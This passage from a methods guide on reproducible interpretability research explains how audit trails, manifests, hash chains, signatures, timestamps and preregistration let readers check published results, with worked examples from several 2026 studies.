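If work stops at the first failure, running the control first takes less time on average whenever the control's chance of failing, divided by the hours it takes, is higher than the reproduction's. For example, with invented figures, if the control takes 2 hours and fails 20% of the time, and the reproduction takes 240 hours and fails half the time, the expected total is 194 hours with the control first and 241 hours with the reproduction first.

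The objection is that a control run on a setup that doesn't match the original may test something else. In the EEG study described earlier, the released code scored about the same as the random-weights control, probably because of its default settings. A tester who saw only those scores could have concluded that pretraining was useless. The same concern applies to Bal's counts, because retraining the degraded autoencoder changed which features it recovered and how many were inactive.

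Running an easy control first is a sound way to decide what to run next, but its outcome isn't evidence about the published result. If the control fails, the tester can put off the more demanding reproduction and report the failure as a finding about their own setup. Using the paper's original weights and saved activations brings that setup closer to the original with little effort. To claim that the published score can't support the paper's conclusion, the tester usually has to match the score and then run the control again.

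## Records and signatures that let others check the work

When a tester reports that a baseline matched and that a perturbation then changed the result, readers have not seen the work. Good records let them check much of it by tracing a published number to the run that produced it, confirming that nobody has altered the files since, and finding out when the tester chose the analysis.

### From a sentence to a run

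Suppose a tester's manuscript says that rewording the IOI prompts lowers faithfulness to 0.84. A reader who doubts this should be able to go from the sentence to a table, from the table to a result file, and from the file to the command, code and environment behind it. The record that makes this possible is an audit trail. One entry might look like this (all the details are invented):

| Field | Example |
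|---|---|
| Claim | "Rewording lowers faithfulness to 0.84", section 4 |
| Table cell | Perturbation table, row "reworded prompts" |
| Result | results/run_017.json, entry "faithfulness", 0.8391 |
| Hash of the result file | SHA-256, all 64 digits |
| Command | python score.py --prompts reworded.json --ablation mean --seed 3 |
| Code | Full commit hash, no uncommitted edits |
| Inputs | Model revision, hash of reworded.json |
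| Environment | Container digest, GPU model and driver |
| Run | Started 3 March, 14:02 UTC; finished normally |
| Plan | Listed in version 1 of the plan |
| Status | Current; replaces run 012 (0.79), which used the wrong prompt file |

The last two fields are easy to leave out. If the tester deletes run 012, a co-author may copy 0.79 back into the paper from an old draft, and readers won't know that the score changed or why. Failed runs also need entries, with the error message and the point where they stopped. A crash during loading is harmless, but stopping a run after seeing a disappointing partial score is a way of selecting results.

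If the tester departs from the plan, the entry should give the date, the reason, and whether the tester had already seen the affected result. Mahale kept a file like this for the multiverse study, adding new entries without editing old ones. The paper should also report any gaps in the records. For example, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained 68 vision models for *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* and report that the saved configurations survive for 66 of them.

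Software can do some of the tracing. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) describes a program that found 136 numerical claims in three demonstration manuscripts. It matched 74 of them (54%) exactly to a value in an analysis table with a recorded hash. Another 48 (35%) were rounded or derived from such a value, and 14 (10%) had no match. An unmatched number may still be correct, but someone has to look it up by hand.

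A wrong number in the manuscript can also match a stored result by accident. If a project stores 500 scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, a mistyped score with two decimal places has about a 99% chance of matching at least one of them after rounding. Tying each number in the manuscript to one named cell in one file is therefore much safer than searching all the results for a match.

### Manifests

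A manifest lists a project's files with their hashes. A reader can check a copy with one command that recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list.

A successful check shows only that the files match the manifest. It doesn't show who wrote the manifest or when, and it still passes if someone replaces both a result file and its manifest entry. It also doesn't show that the recorded command produced the file, because whoever writes the manifest can put any command next to any file.

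Readers need the files as well as their hashes. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested whether activation steering (adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour) has effects specific to the intended concept. Because of the conference's upload size limit, they left out their largest logs but included the hashes, which reviewers can't use until they have the full logs.

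Results from a rerun should usually be compared with the originals using a tolerance rather than hashes, because a new timestamp or a change in the last digit of one score gives a file an entirely different hash. Huang's two sets of result files differed only in the timestamp, but their hashes would not have matched. Hashes are useful for confirming that a stored file is unchanged.

### Hash chains

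A hash chain protects the order of a log as well as its contents, because each hash also covers the one before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h_0 is a fixed starting value.

The example below replaces SHA-256 with a rule simple enough to check by hand, though far too weak for real use. The rule multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds 13 times the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The entries are invented faithfulness scores from three runs, in hundredths, and the starting value is 100.

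| Run | Entry | Recorded hash | Hash if run 2 becomes 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 831 | 831 |
| 2 | 65 | 662 | 935 |
| 3 | 84 | 726 | 637 |

Suppose the researcher later changes run 2 from 65 to 86. A reader who recomputes its hash gets 935 instead of the recorded 662, which exposes the change. If the researcher also replaces 662 with 935, run 3's recorded hash of 726 no longer matches, because 7 × 935 + 13 × 84 is 7,637, which ends in 637. Deleting run 2 also causes a mismatch, since run 3 would then follow run 1 and its hash would be 909.

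But the researcher can recompute every hash from the altered entry onwards, and the new chain will be consistent. Readers will notice only if someone else kept a copy of the original final hash, 726. Removing entries from the end is even easier, because runs 1 and 2 form a valid chain without run 3. Git's history has the same strengths and weaknesses, because each commit's hash covers the commits before it, but the repository's owner can rewrite them all.

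*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a small Python library built around a SHA-256 hash chain. The library is for organisations that deploy language models, such as a bank that needs to find out which version of a chatbot gave a customer bad advice. Each event has an identifier, a time, an event type, the identifiers of the model, dataset and deployment, free-form details, and the previous and current hashes. The first event uses "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. A verification function replays the chain and reports the first entry that doesn't fit.

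According to Ojewale and colleagues, an auditor can replay the chain and check any signatures to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. But as the example shows, a replay can't detect entries missing from the end. They also suggest anchoring the log with an outside timestamping service, which would expose the removal of anything logged before the latest timestamp.

The library records human decisions, such as approvals and waivers, in the same log as training runs and deployments. A research team could record deviations from its plan in this format. Ojewale and colleagues point out that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. For example, the log would show that the team changed its metric an hour after a run finished, but not that the result prompted the change.

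### Signatures

A digital signature is evidence of who approved a file. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone can check it with the public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed that exact version of the file. Readers still have to trust that the public key belongs to the named person and that nobody has stolen the private key.

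A signature on a manifest covers every file the manifest lists, and a signature on a Git commit covers the project's files and history. GitHub labels a commit as verified if its signature matches a key on the committer's account. The label doesn't verify the commit's date, which normally comes from the committer's computer, because Git lets users set the date to any value.

Storing and replacing signing keys is a burden for small teams. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes this work by linking signatures to existing accounts. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub and receives a certificate that expires after about ten minutes. The software signs the file, discards the private key, and records the signature in a public log called Rekor. Readers can then check that a particular email address or automated GitHub workflow signed the file while the certificate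 was valid. They have to trust the login provider and Sigstore instead of the researcher's key storage. The log also permanently displays the signer's email address, which could reveal who wrote a paper under anonymous review.

The Open Source Security Foundation's (OpenSSF) Model Signing tool applies this approach to machine-learning models. It hashes the files in a model's directory, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest through Sigstore or with an ordinary key. If a developer signs its models this way, a tester can confirm that the downloaded weights are the released ones. The signature doesn't cover later changes, such as a library folding and centering the weights when it loads them.

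An in-toto attestation is a signed statement that identifies a file by its hash and makes structured claims about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a related standard, defines such claims about how software was built, including the source code, the build service and its parameters. At SLSA's higher build levels, a hosted service generates and signs the statement, so the code's author can't easily forge it. A research group could use a similar statement to link a result file to a commit. The statement is more convincing if the computing provider signs it than if the researcher signs it on their own laptop.

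These tools come from software security and seem to be rare in interpretability research, where even well-documented projects rely mainly on hashes, Git tags and public archives.

### Outside timestamps and public logs

A timestamping authority receives a file's hash, adds the time and signs the two together. The authority never receives the file itself, so researchers can timestamp a plan without revealing it. The signed timestamp shows that the file existed by that time, even if the researcher's clock was wrong.

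A public log also makes entries hard to remove. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one top hash covers everything. A reader needs only 20 other hashes to confirm that a log of a million entries contains a particular entry. If outsiders keep copies of the top hash, the operator can't delete an old entry without their noticing.

| Device | What a valid check shows | What readers still have to trust |
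|---|---|---|
| Manifest | The files match the list | Who made the list, when, and how the files arose |
| Hash chain | The entries fit together in the recorded order | That nobody rebuilt the chain or cut off its end |
| Digital signature | Someone with the key signed these bytes | Who controls the key, the date, and the truth of the contents |
| Outside timestamp or public log | The file existed by a certain time | The service, and the absence of competing versions |

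A researcher could timestamp the hashes of ten contradictory plans and later reveal only the one that fits the results. A registry that publishes each plan under the researcher's name makes this harder.

### A valid signature on the best of twenty seeds

These records and signatures protect what a researcher chooses to record, but that choice can mislead. Suppose a circuit's faithfulness varies with the random seed and is normally distributed with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.03 (invented numbers). A researcher runs 20 seeds and keeps the best, which on average will score about 0.86. The researcher lists that run in a manifest, signs it and has it timestamped. Every check passes, and a tester who reruns the code with the published seed gets the same score, even though the method averages 0.80 across seeds.

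A complete log would show the other 19 runs, but readers need a way to tell that it is complete. The simplest way is to list every run in the plan beforehand. In its main experiment, *SteerCheck* compared the real steering vector and its exact reverse with 320 random vectors of each of three kinds. The log should therefore have 962 entries, and an automated check confirms that it does, with no duplicates. If a run were missing, a reader could identify it by comparing the log with the plan.

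Counts can also show whether calls to a commercial model are missing. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), a study of simulated survey panels in which a language model plays each person, logged 30,421 requests and 30,397 responses in its last two phases. The paper attributes the 24 missing responses to provider failures and excludes the affected runs from its analysis, but readers can still see that they took place. One command checks all 4,916 main runs from stored data, without calling the model again.

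A team could still try extra seeds on another machine and not report them. If the team published its job records from a shared cluster, or its bills from a cloud provider, they would be some evidence that it hadn't.

Another remedy is to take the seeds from a source the researcher doesn't control. Public randomness beacons, such as the one run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, publish unpredictable numbers at regular times. The team could state in its plan that the seeds will come from the number published at noon the following Monday. Nobody can know these seeds beforehand, so any run that uses them must have happened after noon on Monday. The team could still try other seeds first and adjust its method, but it couldn't pick lucky seeds for the final result.

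### Plans with a date that others can confirm

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, analysis and decision rules before seeing the results. If the plan was to run 20 seeds and report their mean, readers can see that a paper reporting only the best one has departed from it. For a robustness test, the plan should also give the reference value, the tolerance, the perturbations, and the size of drop that would count as fragility. The plan can show that the tester didn't widen the tolerance after the baseline run fell outside it, though it can't show that the run was blind, since the tester already knew the published number.

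Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Structural Dynamics Graph World Model* that they froze their model configurations and decision criteria before viewing the test results of their flood and river-flow forecasts. They also rule out silently deleting failures. These are good rules, but if only the authors can vouch for the freeze date, their report is weak evidence that they followed them. A researcher willing to change the criteria afterwards might also misstate the date, and an honest one can misremember which results they already had.

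Mahale's plan is stronger evidence because it is a tagged commit in a public repository, so readers can see what it contained. For instance, the paper's table of planned outcomes goes from P0 to H2, and a reader can look in the plan for the reason H1 is missing. The hosting service or an archive still needs to confirm the commit's date. Mahale fixed the thresholds on 6 August 2026 and dated the paper 12 August, so an error of a few days would matter.

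*Audit Without Verification* (2026), which studies language models as checkers, publicly registered its plan with the Open Science Framework, a research registry and archive, before collecting its main data. It also froze the prompts and recorded the hash of the text. Others can use the registry to confirm when the plan existed, but not that no data had been collected by then. Seeds from a later beacon number would help show that.

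Researchers often have good reasons to depart from a plan, and readers can allow for this if they know what changed and when. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, repeatedly fed a language model its own output, inserted some text partway through, and measured whether the output changed for good. The planned measure counted a run only if it stayed in the state the inserted text had pushed it into. When the model could see its full history, this measure first reached 50% at about 1,500 inserted tokens. After seeing some of the results, Kaplanski added a looser measure that counts any run that stays out of its original state, which passed 50% at about 400 tokens. Kaplanski treats the looser measure as the main one for safety, but reports both and discloses that the looser one was added later. Readers who worry that it was chosen to fit the results can rely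 on the 1,500-token figure from the planned measure.

A planned analysis can also be a poor one. Mahale had planned to test whether the disagreement rate for statements about circuits exceeds the rate for the circuits' own answers by more than 0.10. The difference was 0.334, which supported the hypothesis. But among circuits of equal size, the difference was below 0.10 at 6 of 10 sizes and negative at 5. Mahale still reported the overall figure because it was planned, but added the breakdown by size so that readers would not be misled.

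### Projects that kept detailed records

Three interpretability projects show what these practices look like in use:

| Project | Main records | Automated check | Disclosed gap or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reblitz-Richardson's calibration paper | Ledger of claims, register of superseded values | A script confirms that two papers use the same shared values | One supporting audit is unreleased |
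| Mahale's multiverse study | Tagged plan, dated file of deviations | 36 checks of the headline results, no failures | One of seven objectives did not run |
| Luo and colleagues' *SteerCheck* | Append-only logs, list of 19 stages of work | A script checks hashes, missing runs and access to held-back data | Three anomalies in the records |

Reblitz-Richardson treats a draft as wrong if it contains a number missing from the claim ledger. A separate register lists withdrawn values beside their replacements, such as the faulty attribution total of 3.05 and the corrected 0.9999. One entry described in the paper seems out of date. It replaces an early verdict about what the model's refusals depend on, based on 11 examples, with a later one based on 23, but the paper says elsewhere that further tests replaced the later verdict too. A reader who relied on the register alone could adopt a conclusion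 that its author no longer holds, so each entry should point to the current value.

Mahale ran the experiments from an uploaded copy of the code and identified its commit by comparing the copy with the repository. All 22 files were identical. Saving the commit hash at the start of each run would make this comparison unnecessary. The main verification script calculates the flip rate in three ways, one of which compares every pair directly, so a mistake in one formula should produce a disagreement. Another script checks every number in the manuscript against values derived from the stored results. The code also generates the tables, which prevents copying errors.

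The *SteerCheck* records list 19 stages, including failures such as a first GPU program that aborted, a design the team rejected for insufficient statistical power, and an early study in which both effects went in the opposite direction from the prediction. Before looking at each set of outputs, the team recorded a hash of the material it had fixed in advance.

Luo and colleagues later used the same hashes to show that a correction hadn't altered any ratings. Three people had rated the model's answers, but all three files carried the rater label R1. Luo and colleagues changed the labels in two of the files to R2 and R3, then showed that undoing this change reproduced the original hashes exactly.

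They also disclosed problems with the records. One type of report did not store the hash of the script that produced it, so they hashed the script afterwards. One seal depended on a file's access time, so reading the file broke it. A spreadsheet of author reviews no longer matched the hash in the signed approval, but rerunning the original program recreated the approved version byte for byte.

In work outside interpretability, Kaplanski published the stored runs along with the code, configurations and reports. Readers need the stored runs to check the paper's numbers, because new calls to the commercial model would not return the same data. Even with no inserted text, two runs from the same prompt ended in different states about 35% of the time.

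A check that compares numbers can miss errors in the text around them. Kaplanski describes the results for the looser measure as rising steadily with the amount of inserted text, but the paper's table has a fall from 0.79 at 1,500 tokens to 0.74 at 2,000. Mahale's count of pre-registered specifications and Reblitz-Richardson's account of the fragile layers, both mentioned earlier, contain the same kind of error. The numbers in these passages are real results, so a program that looks them up would miss the errors, and someone has to read each sentence beside the table it describes.

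### What a small team can afford

Most of these records take little effort if the team sets them up before the first run. One command creates a manifest. Registering a plan is free, and most of the work is writing the plan, which the team needs to do anyway. A short script that launches every run can save the command, commit, environment, exit status and result hash. It may take a day to write, and after that it records failed runs automatically.

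A claim ledger takes more work because someone has to fill it in. The three manuscripts in *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* had about 45 numerical claims each. At three minutes per claim, filling in the ledger would take a little over two hours per paper. Generating the tables from the result files would reduce that time. Few small teams will need anywhere near the 343 software tests that Mahale wrote.

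Storage can be a problem for projects that save every model response. *Audit Without Verification* has 5.6 GB of raw responses, so it releases the smaller derived data behind every figure, and the rest is due to be archived on publication.

Saved records often help the original team before they help outsiders. Because Luo and colleagues had saved their random seed and the result for every vector, they could later reconstruct all 960 random vectors and run an analysis they had not planned. They found that a quarter of the vectors in their strictest control group pointed in largely the same direction as the real one (a cosine similarity of at least 0.5), which limits what that control can show. The new analysis runs in under a minute without a GPU.

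Liang and colleagues suspected that their software was producing false detections because of how it chose which stage of a probe's training to keep. They first reproduced stored results bit for bit as a baseline, with 57 false detections in 120 tests. When they changed the selection rule, which also changed when training stopped, the count fell to 0. In a further experiment they kept the length of training fixed and the count still fell, from 50 to 0, so the choice of stage was responsible.

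If time is short, a log of every run, a manifest and a plan with a date recorded by an outside party should come before signatures. Small teams are more likely to lose a configuration file, copy a number from an old draft or forget to mention a failed run than to have their results forged, and signatures don't prevent those mistakes. Signatures are more useful when files pass between organisations that don't fully trust each other, as in an audit for a regulator.

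Elaborate records, such as thousands of hashes, can also make a study look more reliable to readers than it is, especially if nobody outside the team ever runs the checks. A simple test is to give a colleague a fresh copy of the repository and ask them to trace a randomly chosen number back to the run that produced it. If they need the author's help, the record is incomplete.
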